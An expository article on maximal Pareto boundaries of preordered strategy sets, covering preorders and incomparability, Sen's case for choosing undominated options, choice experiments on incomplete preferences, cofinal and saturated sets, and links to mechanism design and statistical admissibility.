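# Maximal Pareto boundaries of preordered strategy sets: finding the undominated options and what the choice costs

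## Preorders on a set of strategies

A preorder is a relation, "at least as good as", that ranks a set of options but allows ties and can leave some pairs unranked. Decision theorists use preorders when a choice is judged by several people or several standards at once, because such a choice often has no single best option. Usually there is a group of options that no other option beats. These options are called maximal, or undominated, and together they form the maximal boundary of the set. Economists and engineers also call it the Pareto boundary or Pareto front, after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), the Italian engineer and economist who introduced this way of comparing options on several objectives.

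*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) introduces the idea with a buyer choosing among four cars: a VW Beetle (€3,000, 120 km/h), a BMW (€50,000, 210 km/h), a Lincoln limousine (€60,000, 130 km/h) and a Ferrari (€100,000, 232 km/h). The buyer cares only about a low price and a high top speed. The BMW is cheaper and faster than the Lincoln, so the buyer can rule out the Lincoln. Among the other three, each faster car costs more. The Beetle, the BMW and the Ferrari therefore form the boundary, and choosing between them takes a further judgement about what speed is worth.

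### The relation and its four cases

A strategy set is the set of options open to whoever is choosing. The word "strategy" comes from game theory, but a strategy set does not require an opponent, and its members can be cars, building designs or investment plans. Write x ≿ y for "x is at least as good as y". The relation is a preorder when it meets two conditions:

- Reflexivity: x ≿ x for every option x.
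- Transitivity: if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z.

A preorder is "not necessarily complete" (Blackorby, 2018, *Preordering*). Completeness requires that x ≿ y or y ≿ x for every pair x, y.

Strict preference and indifference need no axioms of their own. Preference logic usually takes "at least as good as" (≿) as its basic relation and derives the other two from it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). For any x and y, x ≿ y may hold or fail, and so may y ≿ x, which gives four combinations.

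| | y ≿ x holds | y ≿ x fails |
|---|---|---|
| **x ≿ y holds** | x and y are indifferent (x ~ y) | x is strictly preferred to y (x ≻ y) |
| **x ≿ y fails** | y is strictly preferred to x (y ≻ x) | x and y are incomparable (x ∥ y) |

Any two different options stand in exactly one of these four relations. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, set out the same four cases for a decision maker's preferences, and *Arrovian juntas* does so for voting.

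Gaps in a ranking arise for different reasons. The chooser may not have thought the matter through, and reflection would then fill the gap in one particular way. Sometimes the chooser could fill it in several ways. Other gaps may never close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot decide which would be worse, losing the Giza pyramids or letting giant pandas die out. Some gaps do no harm, as when someone who knows that she prefers A to B, C, D and E chooses A without ranking the other four.

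Philosophers have argued a good deal about transitivity. A standard counterexample uses a thousand cups of coffee, where the first has no sugar and each later cup has one more grain than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may call each neighbouring pair equally good and still clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. No preorder can describe these preferences, because transitivity would make the first and last cups equally good. Rankings based on numerical payoffs avoid this problem because "greater than or equal to" is transitive on numbers.

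Terminology varies between fields. *A Catalogue of Properties of Binary Relations* (2026) lists "quasi-order" as a synonym for preorder and "total preorder" as the term for a complete preorder. "Weak ordering" is ambiguous, since Blackorby applies it to any preorder and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy only to complete ones.

Carfì (2008), in *Optimal boundaries for decisions*, defines an option x in a set S as maximal when no option in S is strictly preferred to x. The maximal boundary of S is the set of all its maximal options. Carfì also proves that x is maximal exactly when every option in S at least as good as x is indifferent to x, because any option at least as good as x is either indifferent to x or strictly preferred to it. A maximal option need not be a greatest one, meaning an option at least as good as every other, because it may be incomparable with some of them.

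### Grouping indifferent options

A partial order is a preorder in which x ≿ y and y ≿ x together imply that x and y are the same option. Any preorder becomes a partial order if we treat indifferent options as a single option.

For each option x, let [x] be the class of options indifferent to x. Indifference is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so these classes divide the set into groups that do not overlap. The class [x] is at least as good as [y] when x ≿ y. This ranking does not depend on which members are compared, because if x′ ~ x and y′ ~ y, then x ≿ y gives x′ ≿ x ≿ y ≿ y′, and so x′ ≿ y′ by transitivity. If two classes are each at least as good as the other, their members are indifferent, so the classes are the same. The ranking therefore has no ties between different classes, but two classes are still incomparable if their members are.

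Emmerich and Deutz illustrate the difference between a preorder and a partial order with the complex numbers, ranked by distance from zero. The numbers 1 and −1 are different but equally far from zero, so this ranking is a preorder and not a partial order. Grouping equally ranked numbers turns each circle around zero into one item and ranks the circles by radius.

An indifference class is maximal exactly when its members are, so grouping strategies into these classes does not change which ones are undominated. Grouping does discard the number of strategies in each class, which may matter to someone who must carry out a particular strategy. Carfì complains that the existing theory of optimal boundaries deals only with partial orders and so often ignores indifference.

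### Rankings that come from payoffs

A payoff function u gives each strategy a number, with higher numbers better. (Texts on optimisation often minimise a function instead, which reverses the direction and makes the undominated options minimal.) A single payoff function produces a complete preorder: x ≿ y when u(x) ≥ u(y). Any two strategies can be compared, though they may tie. For example, when Carfì ranks points of the plane by the product of their coordinates, the points (1, 1) and (2, ½) are indifferent.

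Payoff functions u₁, …, uₙ define the Pareto order, in which x ≿ y when uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every i. Strategy x is strictly preferred to y when x does at least as well on every payoff and better on at least one. If x does better on one payoff and y does better on another, they are incomparable, however large either difference is. For example, a strategy with payoffs (1000, 1) is incomparable with one with payoffs (1, 2), because the Pareto order does not specify how much of one payoff makes up for a loss in another.

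The Pareto order on strategies is in general only a preorder, because different strategies can yield the same list of payoffs. Replacing each strategy with its list of payoffs is an instance of grouping indifferent options. The Pareto order on these lists is a partial order, because two lists that agree in every entry are the same list.

The payoffs can belong to several people, such as friends with different tastes planning a holiday together. They can also belong to several criteria, such as the cost, sustainability, aesthetics and fire safety of a new building, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Or they can belong to several states of the world. A farmer who has no idea how likely rain is can compare crops by their yields in a wet year and in a dry year. One person's incomplete preferences can be read this way too. *Expected multi-utility representations* treats them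 as the comparisons on which several complete rankings all agree, and notes that some decision makers do consist of several agents.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) is about choices between lotteries, but the same interpretation applies to options of any kind.

Preorders on strategies also arise in games. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017) quotes an older description of games that pay out in "men, ships, money", whose relative values nobody can determine. A player can also rank strategies by how each fares against the opponent's possible strategies. *On categorical approach to derived preference relations in some decision making problems* derives such rankings from outcomes that the player can only partly order.

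Preorders can be built from statements of preference instead of numbers, as Fargier and Mengin do. In their example, a traveller would rather leave now than next month, prefers city 3 to city 1 and city 1 to city 2, all else being equal, and prefers to fly when leaving now. These statements rank many trips, but they do not determine whether flying to city 2 now is better than driving to city 1 now.

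Payoffs can nevertheless reproduce any preorder. A multi-utility representation is a family of functions such that x ≿ y exactly when every function in the family gives x at least as high a value as y. Every preorder has one, a result that *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits to *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (Evren and Ok, 2011). One proof uses, for each option z, a payoff u_z that equals 1 for options at least as good as z and 0 for all others. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x scores no lower than y on any of these payoffs. Conversely, if x scores no lower than y on all of them, then x scores 1 on u_y, because y scores 1 there by reflexivity, and so x ≿ y.

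Every preorder is therefore the Pareto order of some family of payoffs. The family may be very large, since this construction uses one payoff for each option. Evren and Ok found that representations exist under surprisingly weak conditions, unless the family has to be finite.

### Six strategies with two payoffs

A set of six strategies is enough to show all four relations at once.

| Strategy | Payoff 1 | Payoff 2 |
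|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 3 |
| b′ | 3 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 6 |
| d | 2 | 2 |
| e | 1 | 1 |

The six strategies form 15 pairs, which the Pareto order sorts as follows.

| Relation | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Strictly ranked (7) | a ≻ e, b ≻ d, b ≻ e, b′ ≻ d, b′ ≻ e, c ≻ e, d ≻ e |
| Indifferent (1) | b ~ b′ |
| Incomparable (7) | a ∥ b, a ∥ b′, a ∥ c, a ∥ d, b ∥ c, b′ ∥ c, c ∥ d |

Strategy d is not maximal because b and b′ both score higher on each payoff. Strategy e is not maximal because all five other strategies are strictly preferred to it; a ties with e on payoff 2 but scores higher on payoff 1. No strategy is strictly preferred to a, b, b′ or c, so the maximal boundary is {a, b, b′, c}. Grouping equivalent strategies gives five classes, of which {a}, {b, b′} and {c} are maximal.

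Closing the gaps by declaring incomparable strategies equally good can violate transitivity. In the example, strategy b is incomparable with a, and a is incomparable with d. If b ~ a and a ~ d, transitivity would require b ~ d, but b is strictly preferred to d because it does better on both counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that if conflicts are treated as ties, a small disadvantage on one dimension can cancel a large advantage on another. *Arrovian juntas* likewise favours "incomparable" over "equivalent" where a voting system cannot decide between two alternatives.

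Whether a strategy is on the boundary depends on what else is available. Without b and b′, no remaining strategy would be strictly preferred to d, so d would join a and c on the boundary. Similarly, if the car buyer refuses silver cars, the silver BMW is excluded and the Lincoln becomes undominated.

Adding a payoff can also enlarge the boundary. If the buyer also wants a long car, the eight-metre Lincoln joins the boundary. Emmerich and Deutz state as a general rule that an undominated option stays undominated when objectives are added, but the rule needs an exception for ties. If b and b′ tie on the first two payoffs and a third gives b a 1 and b′ a 0, then b is strictly preferred to b′, and b′ leaves the boundary.

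With infinitely many strategies, the maximal boundary can be a line or a curve. In Carfì's example, the strategies are the points of a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and each point's coordinates are its payoffs. The triangle's maximal boundary is the sloping side from (1, 0) to (0, 2). If only the two sides that meet at (0, 0) are available, the boundary contains only the points (1, 0) and (0, 2). For a disc centred on the origin, the boundary is the quarter of the disc's edge where neither coordinate is negative.

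A finite, non-empty set always has at least one undominated option. An infinite set may have none, and in some sets every option is undominated. Even when the boundary exists and excludes some options, further argument is needed to show that a chooser can discard them without loss. Finding the boundary in a large set also takes work. Another question is how much information would be lost if a single score replaced the preorder. A chooser who treats every undominated option as acceptable, picking a on one occasion and c on another, may end up worse off as a result.

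## Undominated is not the same as best

An option can be undominated because it is at least as good as every other option or because it is incomparable with its rivals. It is natural to call it the best option only in the first case. The difference matters because, according to most theories of rational choice, people should choose the best option, and a set with incomparable options may not contain one.

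### Maximal and greatest options

An option in a set S is maximal if nothing in S is strictly preferred to it, and greatest if it is at least as good as everything in S. Every greatest option x is maximal, because x ≿ y for every y in S, which rules out y ≻ x. A maximal option need not be greatest. Among the six strategies above, a (6, 1) and c (1, 6) are both maximal, but neither is greatest because they are incomparable.

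Two maximal options are always either indifferent or incomparable, since a strict preference between them would mean that one of them was not maximal.

If S has a greatest option g, every maximal option is also greatest. By Carfì's test, any option at least as good as a maximal option x is indifferent to it, so g ~ x and therefore x ≿ g. Since g ≿ y for every y in S, transitivity gives x ≿ y for every y in S. The maximal options therefore form a single indifference class. In an infinite set, the maximal options can form a single indifference class even when no option is greatest. One example is the set containing the numbers 1, 2, 3, … in their usual order and one more option that is incomparable with all of them. That option is the only maximal one, because every number has a larger number above it, but it is not greatest, because it is not at least as good as any of the numbers.

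Maximal and greatest options also coincide under a complete preorder. If x is maximal and y is any other option, completeness gives x ≿ y or y ≿ x. In the second case x ≿ y must also hold, because otherwise y would be strictly preferred to x. Completeness is not necessary, however. Adding a strategy with payoffs (7, 7) to the six would give the set a greatest option while leaving a and c incomparable.

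### Weak Pareto efficiency

When options are ranked by several payoffs, an option is Pareto efficient if it is maximal under the Pareto order. It is weakly Pareto efficient if no available option is better on every payoff. Suppose the only options have payoffs (1, 2) and (1, 1). The Pareto order ranks (1, 2) strictly higher because it ties on the first payoff and is better on the second, so (1, 1) is not Pareto efficient. But (1, 1) is weakly Pareto efficient, because (1, 2) is not better on the first payoff.

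Every efficient option is weakly efficient, but there can be many weakly efficient options that are not efficient. On the two sides of Carfì's triangle that meet at (0, 0), only the far ends, (1, 0) and (0, 2), are efficient. But every point on these sides is weakly efficient, because no point on them has two positive coordinates and so none beats another on both payoffs.

Weakly efficient options are maximal under a different preorder, in which x is at least as good as y only when x does better on every payoff or has the same payoffs. That preorder treats (1, 2) and (1, 1) as incomparable. An argument for choosing maximal options therefore supports choosing (1, 1) only if the chooser cannot rank the two, and anyone who cares at all about the second payoff can rank them.

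### Sen's argument for maximal options

The economist Amartya Sen argues that a rational chooser needs only a maximal option, not a greatest one. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) developed the idea for economics, and *Reason and Justice* (Sen 2016) applied it to ethics and theories of justice. The argument rests on four premises.

1. **Good reasoning can leave options unranked.** Sen imagines Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism who can stop only one of two attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf may conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Sen regards this as a finished judgement, since Ashraf has answered both questions about the pair and the answer to each is no.
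2. **People often have to choose anyway.** Sen calls this "decisional inescapability". It applies to gaps that will never close, which Sen calls assertive, and to tentative ones that more information or thought might close after the decision is due.
3. **An incomplete ranking still excludes some options.** If x and y are unranked but both are better than z, the chooser has a reason to reject z and no such reason to reject x or y. Ashraf can be sure, for example, that losing Nineveh is less bad than losing the whole of Syria.
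4. **Waiting for a best option can be worse than choosing a maximal one.** Buridan's ass, in the old philosophical story, starves between two haystacks because it cannot work out which is better. Either haystack would have been better than starving.

Sen concludes that choosing any maximal option is reasonable. Someone who insists on a complete ranking must explain why one has to exist, and Sen thinks the answer that it would make decisions easier begs the question. The lack of a common unit of measurement isn't the problem either, since a person who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them.

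Critics dispute the step from the premises to the conclusion. The donkey's case shows that either haystack is better than starvation, but not that this is enough to justify taking one haystack instead of the other. The missing justification matters more when the unranked alternatives are a city and a thousand lives.

Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, argues that when an incomplete ranking leaves no best option, the chooser faces a "hard choice", in which no available choice is rationally justified. Sen's rule picks out a set of options, but Jitendranath denies that belonging to this set justifies choosing one of them. Two tests that Sen proposed for judging principles support the objection. They ask whether a principle has acceptable implications in particular cases and whether it fits with more basic principles. Jitendranath also claims that cyclic preferences are less troublesome,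 because someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a can treat all three as equally good and pick any of them. A preorder cannot contain such a cycle, so only the objection about incompleteness applies to preorders.

The philosopher Isaac Levi offered a stricter rule than Sen's. As Jitendranath describes it, the chooser has several permissible scoring methods, including combinations of them, and may choose only an option that comes first under at least one. Suppose the permissible scores for the six strategies are the two payoffs and all their weighted averages. With a weight of w on payoff 1 and 1 − w on payoff 2, strategy a scores 1 + 5w, c scores 6 − 5w and b scores 3. The scores of a and c always add up to 7, so at least one of them is 3.5 or more, and b never comes first. Levi's rule therefore excludes b, which Sen's rule allows. But Levi's rule needs scores whose differences are meaningful,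 which a preorder does not supply.

Other philosophers take Sen's side. Nien-hê Hsieh (2007) drew on Sen's views in *Is Incomparability a Problem for Anyone?*, and Gerald Gaus (2010) used a version of the rule in political philosophy, in which the chooser treats every maximal option as if it were best. Michael Stocker rejects an assumption that Sen and Jitendranath share, that only an option's merits relative to its rivals can justify choosing it. On Stocker's view, an option's own merits can be enough, so a person can be justified in choosing something because it is beautiful, without showing that it is at least as beautiful as the alternatives.

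A defender of Sen can also answer the complaint that the rule permits too much. Payoffs of (1000, 1) and (1, 2) are incomparable under the Pareto order, so the rule allows either. If giving up 999 units of the first payoff for one unit of the second is plainly foolish, the chooser has a preference that the Pareto order omits, and the remedy is to add it to the ranking. This reply works for a single decision, but a series of individually permissible choices can still leave a person worse off.

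### Choosing from different menus

Suppose a person selects every undominated option from each menu. If x is selected from a menu, it is still selected after other options are removed, because removing options cannot introduce one that is strictly preferred to x. Economists call this contraction consistency, or Sen's property α.

Adding an option can have a less familiar effect. If we add strategy f, with payoffs (4, 4), to strategies a (6, 1) and b (3, 3) from the earlier example, f is strictly preferred to b and incomparable with a.

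| Menu | Undominated options |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a and b |
| {a, f} | a and f |
| {b, f} | f |
| {a, b, f} | a and f |

The person selects both a and b when they are the only options, but selects a and rejects b once f is available. This could not happen under a complete preorder, where selecting both from the pair would mean the person was indifferent between them. Anything strictly preferred to b would then also be strictly preferred to a, so adding it would eliminate both. Treating undominated options as equally good therefore works for only one menu at a time.

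The same pattern violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of consistent choice in economics. Because the person selects b when a is available, the axiom requires that whenever they select a from a larger menu, they also select b. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) based a theory of choice on a weaker axiom that allows this behaviour, and argued that an observer may be able to use choices to distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

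A reversal like the one in the table is good evidence of a gap, because indifference between a and b would rule it out. The absence of a reversal is much weaker evidence that there is no gap, because the undominated set depends only on strict preferences. Replacing every indifference in a preorder with incomparability therefore leaves all the selections unchanged. Someone who always selects b and b′ together may regard them as equally good or may be unable to compare them.

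### Testing whether people choose this way

An option is undominated in a menu exactly when no other option in the menu beats it in a pairwise comparison. An experimenter who sees a person's selections from every pair can therefore predict their selections from all larger menus and test those predictions. Shops and surveys rarely produce data on every pair. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) study an analyst who cannot choose the menus. They show that without completeness, testing the model is computationally hard and may even require an infinite dataset.

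The difficulty arises partly because a rejection gives the analyst less information when preferences are incomplete. If preferences are complete, a person strictly prefers each option they select to every option they reject from the same menu. If preferences are incomplete, a rejected option in a finite menu is worse than at least one of the selected options, but the analyst does not know which. With three candidates for each of twenty rejections, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible explanations, and the analyst needs one that also fits all the other choices.

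When a menu is infinite, a finite number of observations may not be enough to refute the model. Suppose a person rejects only y from the menu {y, z₁, z₂, …} but selects both options from every pair {y, zᵢ}. These choices contradict the model, because rejecting y implies that some zᵢ is strictly preferred to it, while selecting both options from every pair implies that none is. But any finite set of observations omits some pair, and the zᵢ in that pair could be the one that dominates y. If preferences were complete, the large menu and any one pair would be enough to reveal the contradiction.

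In the December 2024 version of *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou avoided these problems by using few options and choosing which menus participants saw. The experiment had 282 participants, recruited in St Andrews, Scotland, between 2019 and 2021. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards, and each participant saw all 50 possible menus of two, three or four options. Participants could select as many options as they liked from each menu. Half had to select at least one, while the other half could answer "I'm not choosing now".

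At the end, the computer picked one of the 50 menus at random for payment. Participants who had selected only some of its options could take any one option, but received less cash if they took one they had not selected. Those who had selected everything received a random option. Those who had postponed the decision now made it and received £2.10 in cash, slightly less than the full cash reward. Gerasimou excluded nine people who had postponed every decision or selected everything every time, which left 273.

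The analysis compared three models. A utility maximiser has a complete preorder and selects the greatest options. An undominated chooser has an incomplete preorder and selects all the maximal options. A dominant chooser also has an incomplete preorder, but selects the greatest options when there are any and otherwise postpones the decision. There are 209,527 possible preorders on six options, of which 4,683 are complete, so a computer can try them all. The program scored each person's distance from each model from 0 to 50, giving partial credit when a selection overlapped with the predicted one. For example, selecting one of two predicted options counted as half a mistake on that menu. Gerasimou counted a score of 5 or less as a good fit.

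| Best-fitting model | Had to choose (138 people) | Could postpone (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 61 | 30 |
| Undominated choice | 16 | 7 |
| Dominant choice | – | 37 |
| No good fit | 61 | 61 |

The undominated choice model was the best fit for 23 people, about 8% of those analysed, though it fitted none of them perfectly. These fits are unlikely to be due to chance, since the closest fit to the model among 10,000 simulated random choosers had a score of 13.92. The count may be a little low because Gerasimou resolved every tie in favour of utility maximisation. For 16 of the 23, the estimated preferences met the condition under which Eliaz and Ok's method separates indifference from incomparability.

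Participants who could postpone a decision were far more likely to hold out for a greatest option than to select all the maximal ones. The two groups took part on different dates, so differences between the participants may explain some of the contrast between the columns. The result does not count against Sen's argument, which is about what is reasonable and applies most strongly when a choice cannot be postponed, because these participants lost little by waiting.

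Other evidence on incomplete preferences is mixed. Bouacida had earlier offered people menus drawn from four paid tasks, with a small bonus for each extra task they selected, and found that allowing for incomplete preferences did not explain more people's choices. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to rank gambles for money, and about 40% occasionally expressed incomplete preferences. Incompleteness was about as common among people with precise beliefs about the odds as among people with vague ones, which suggests that it came more from unsettled tastes than from uncertainty about the facts.

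Forcing people to choose made their choices less consistent in both experiments that tested it. Nielsen and Rigotti found more inconsistencies and reversals when they required a choice. In Gerasimou's experiment, 17 of the 135 people who could postpone made choices that fitted utility maximisation perfectly on the menus they didn't postpone, compared with 5 of the 138 who could not postpone. We would expect this if some people have gaps in their preferences and fill them arbitrarily when forced to choose. But postponing also lets people skip menus on which they might have made mistakes, so we cannot tell from the comparison how many of the inconsistencies came from real gaps.

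## When the boundary can stand in for the whole set

A chooser who rejects strategy d from the six strategies loses nothing, because b is better on both payoffs and is still available. Discarding every option off the boundary is also safe if, for each one, the boundary contains something at least as good. This condition can fail in an infinite set, because the option that beats a rejected option may itself be off the boundary, and so may the option that beats that one, without end.

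### Cofinal sets

A subset C of a set S is cofinal if for every x in S there is some c in C with c ≿ x. We then say that c covers x. S is always cofinal in itself, so the useful cofinal sets are the small ones. A single option forms a cofinal set exactly when it is a greatest option. Among the numbers 1, 2, 3, …, the even numbers are cofinal because every number is smaller than some even number. The odd numbers are cofinal for the same reason.

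In a partial order, as Carfì proves, the maximal boundary is the intersection of all the cofinal sets. The proof has two halves.

- Every cofinal set contains every maximal option. Suppose x is maximal and C is cofinal. Then C contains some c ≿ x. Because x is maximal, c must be indifferent to x, and in a partial order that makes c and x the same option. So x is in C.
- Some cofinal set omits any option x that is not maximal. Choose y ≻ x and remove x from S. The remaining options are still cofinal, because y covers x and every other option covers itself.

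The even numbers and the odd numbers are both cofinal but have no member in common, so the intersection of all cofinal sets is empty, which agrees with the fact that no number is maximal.

A smallest cofinal set is a cofinal set that every other cofinal set contains. In a partial order, one exists exactly when the boundary is cofinal. If the boundary is cofinal, it is the smallest cofinal set, since every cofinal set contains it. Conversely, if there is a smallest cofinal set, it equals the intersection of all cofinal sets, which is the boundary.

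When the boundary is not cofinal, every cofinal set contains some option x off the boundary and another option strictly preferred to x, so removing x leaves the set cofinal. A chooser could keep removing options in this way forever without reaching a cofinal set that can't be reduced further.

In a finite set, every option has a maximal option at least as good as it. If we start from any option and keep moving to a strictly preferred one, transitivity prevents us from returning to an earlier option, so we must eventually stop at a maximal one. In infinite sets, continuity conditions can guarantee the same result.

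### Ties and saturated sets

The theorem does not hold when indifference is allowed. In the running example, {a, b, c} is cofinal because b covers b′, d and e, but it omits b′, which is maximal. The set {a, b′, c} is also cofinal, and it omits b. Every cofinal set must contain a, c and at least one of b and b′, so the intersection of all cofinal sets is {a, c}. This intersection is smaller than the boundary and covers neither b nor d.

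Carfì repairs the theorem with saturated sets. A set is saturated if it contains every option indifferent to one of its members, so {a, b, c} is not saturated and {a, b, b′, c} is. In any preorder, the maximal boundary is the intersection of all the saturated cofinal sets. The first half of the earlier proof still works, since a saturated set that contains some c ~ x must also contain x. In the second half, we remove the whole indifference class of x instead of x alone. The remaining set is saturated, and any y ≻ x covers the entire removed class.

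The six strategies have four saturated cofinal sets: {a, b, b′, c} alone, with d, with e, and with both. Their intersection is {a, b, b′, c}, in agreement with the theorem. The boundary is always saturated, because anything strictly preferred to b′ would also be strictly preferred to b. A smallest saturated cofinal set therefore exists exactly when the boundary is cofinal.

The boundary can be far larger than a cofinal set needs to be. Under Carfì's ranking by the product of coordinates, if only points whose product lies between 0 and 1 are allowed, the single point (1, 1) is cofinal, but the boundary is the whole curve xy = 1, including (−1, −1). Someone who cares only about the product can keep one point and discard the rest. If another consideration might later separate the tied points, it is safer to keep them all.

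### Undominated options that do not cover the rest

Carfì gives two examples in which a boundary exists but does not cover the set. Both use the Pareto order and the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

In the first, remove the upper half of the sloping edge, from (0, 1) down to and including (½, ½). The boundary of what remains is the lower half of the edge, from (1, 0) up to but excluding (½, ½), because every other remaining point has a better one slightly further up or to the right. Every boundary point has a second payoff below ½, so none covers a point whose second payoff is ½ or more, such as (0, ½). A person who cares only about the second payoff can get as close to 1 as they like from the whole remaining set, but always gets less than ½ from the boundary.

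The second set is closed, so no part of its edge is missing, but it is unbounded. It consists of the whole triangle and an endless strip to the right, made up of all points whose first payoff is at least 0 and whose second payoff is between 0 and ½. Every point in the strip is dominated by the point one unit to its right. The undominated points are those on the sloping edge whose second payoff exceeds ½, from (0, 1) down to but excluding (½, ½). Their first payoffs are below ½, so they do not cover (1, 0). A person who cares about the first payoff gives up an unlimited amount by looking only at the boundary.

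The same failure occurs in mechanism design, which studies how to write the rules of a game so that the players' choices lead to a desired outcome. Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, showed that if the designer may use any rules and preferences satisfy a basic condition, then for any social goal there is a game that achieves it, assuming players choose only undominated strategies. But some of the games used to prove this reward whoever announces the highest integer. Any integer then does worse than a larger one, so the assumption rules out all of these announcements, although no undominated strategy dominates them.

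A player in such a game has no good reason to play only undominated strategies, since these may be worse than an announcement the assumption forbids. Jackson therefore examined bounded mechanisms, in which every dominated strategy is dominated by an undominated one. Equivalently, each player's undominated strategies are cofinal.

### Finding a maximum on the boundary

Finding the boundary is often worthwhile even when there is a single number to maximise, because it can leave fewer options to search. How much it helps depends on how that number relates to the preorder.

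A function f is strictly increasing if it is equal for indifferent options and higher for strictly preferred ones. Such a function can reach its maximum only on the boundary. If x is off the boundary, some y in the set is strictly preferred to x, so f(y) > f(x) and x does not maximise f. For example, the sum of the two payoffs is strictly increasing under the Pareto order. Among the six strategies, the sum is 7 for a and c, 6 for b and b′, 4 for d and 2 for e. The maximisers, a and c, are both on the boundary.

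This argument works even if the boundary is not cofinal, but only if f has a maximum. Carfì claims more broadly in the abstract that maximising f over the full set reduces to maximising it over the boundary, even when "maximising" means finding only the least upper bound of its values. That claim requires either an attained maximum or a cofinal boundary. In the triangle with the upper half of its edge removed, let f be the first payoff plus twice the second. Over the full set, f gets as close to 2 as we like near the missing corner (0, 1), but on the boundary it stays below 1½, so searching only the boundary would give the wrong least upper bound.

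A weakly increasing function satisfies the looser condition that f(x) ≥ f(y) whenever x ≿ y, so it may give two options the same value even when one is strictly preferred to the other. For example, let f be 1 for strategies whose first payoff is at least 2 and 0 for the others. Then a, b, b′ and d all maximize f, even though d is not on the boundary.

If the boundary is cofinal, however, any weakly increasing function f that has a maximum reaches it on the boundary. Suppose x maximises f. Some maximal option m covers x, so f(m) ≥ f(x), and m also maximises f. The same reasoning applies to any cofinal set, so searching {a, b, c} would be enough.

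The result fails without cofinality. Carfì's counterexample is the interior of the triangle together with the corner (1, 0). Every interior point has a better interior point nearby, so (1, 0) is the only undominated option. The function f equals 1 at points whose first payoff is at least ¼ and whose second is at least ½, and 0 elsewhere. It is weakly increasing and reaches its maximum of 1 at interior points such as (¼, ½), but it is 0 at (1, 0), the only point on the Pareto boundary.

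Someone with a function to maximise can choose a preorder to suit it, even if that preorder expresses nobody's preferences. Carfì does this for a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms each decide how much to produce. Firm 1 produces x and firm 2 produces y, both between 0 and 1, and firm 1's profit is x(1 − x − y). (Carfì works with losses, which reverses the sign.) To find the highest profit firm 1 could make from any pair of outputs, we can split the square of possible pairs along the line 2x + y = 1.

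1. Where 2x + y is at least 1, an increase in either output never raises firm 1's profit. Rank a pair higher when both outputs are lower. Profit is weakly increasing under this preorder, and the boundary is the line segment from (0, 1) to (½, 0). It is cofinal, because reducing both outputs in proportion brings any pair in the region onto the segment.
2. Where 2x + y is at most 1, profit never falls when x rises or y falls. Rank a pair higher when x is higher and y is lower. The pair (½, 0) is then the greatest option in the region.

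The point (½, 0) is also an end of the segment, so we need to search only the segment. There, y = 1 − 2x, and the profit simplifies to x². The maximum is therefore ¼, when firm 1 produces ½ and firm 2 produces nothing. By symmetry, firm 2's maximum profit is also ¼, which it reaches only when firm 1 produces nothing, so the two firms cannot reach their maximum profits together.

### The boundary and the edge of the set

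In all the planar examples under the Pareto order, the undominated points lie on the geometric edge of the set. Under other preorders they may not, despite the name "boundary".

A point is on the topological edge of S if every neighbourhood of it contains points inside S and points outside it. Carfì shows that the maximal boundary lies on this edge if every point of the surrounding space has strictly preferred points arbitrarily close to it. To see why, take a maximal point x of S. Every neighbourhood of x contains x itself, which is in S, and some y ≻ x, which must lie outside S because x is maximal.

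The Pareto order on the plane meets the condition, because adding a tiny amount to both coordinates of any point gives a better one. The converse is false, since most of a disc's edge is not maximal. The condition also doesn't restrict the boundary's shape, and the boundary can be disconnected even when the set is connected. One example is the set made up of the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and the segment from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The point (2, 0) is better than every other point on the second segment, including the corner (1, 0), so the boundary consists of the first segment without (1, 0), plus the isolated point (2, 0).

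If points are better the closer they are to the origin, no point is strictly preferred to the origin, so the condition fails there. In the square with corners (±1, ±1), the origin is the only maximal point, and it lies at the center rather than on the edge. Carfì uses the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but the origin is a corner of that square and so lies on its edge. The condition also fails for whole numbers, because the next number up is always one unit away.

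A strategy in the interior of the strategy set can produce a payoff on the edge of the payoff range. Suppose a strategy is a number t between 0 and 2, and its payoff is −(t − 1)². The best strategy, t = 1, is in the middle of the strategy set, but its payoff of 0 is at the top of the payoff range. An algorithm that searches only the edge of the strategy set would miss this strategy.

### Admissible rules in statistics

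Statisticians developed much of the same theory independently. In the framework of Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, a decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation. Its risk in a given state of the world is its average loss in that state. One rule is at least as good as another if its risk is no higher in any state. This is a Pareto order with one payoff for each state, where lower risk means a higher payoff.

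The lecture notes *Decision Theory* (2003) set out the standard terms, which correspond closely to those of order theory.

| Statistics | Order theory |
|---|---|
| Admissible rule | Maximal option |
| Essentially complete class | Cofinal set |
| Complete class | Set with something strictly preferred to each option outside it |

In the running example, {a, b, c} is essentially complete but not complete, because nothing in it is strictly preferred to b′. Every saturated cofinal set is complete, because if it omits x, the member that covers x cannot be indifferent to x and so must be strictly preferred to it.

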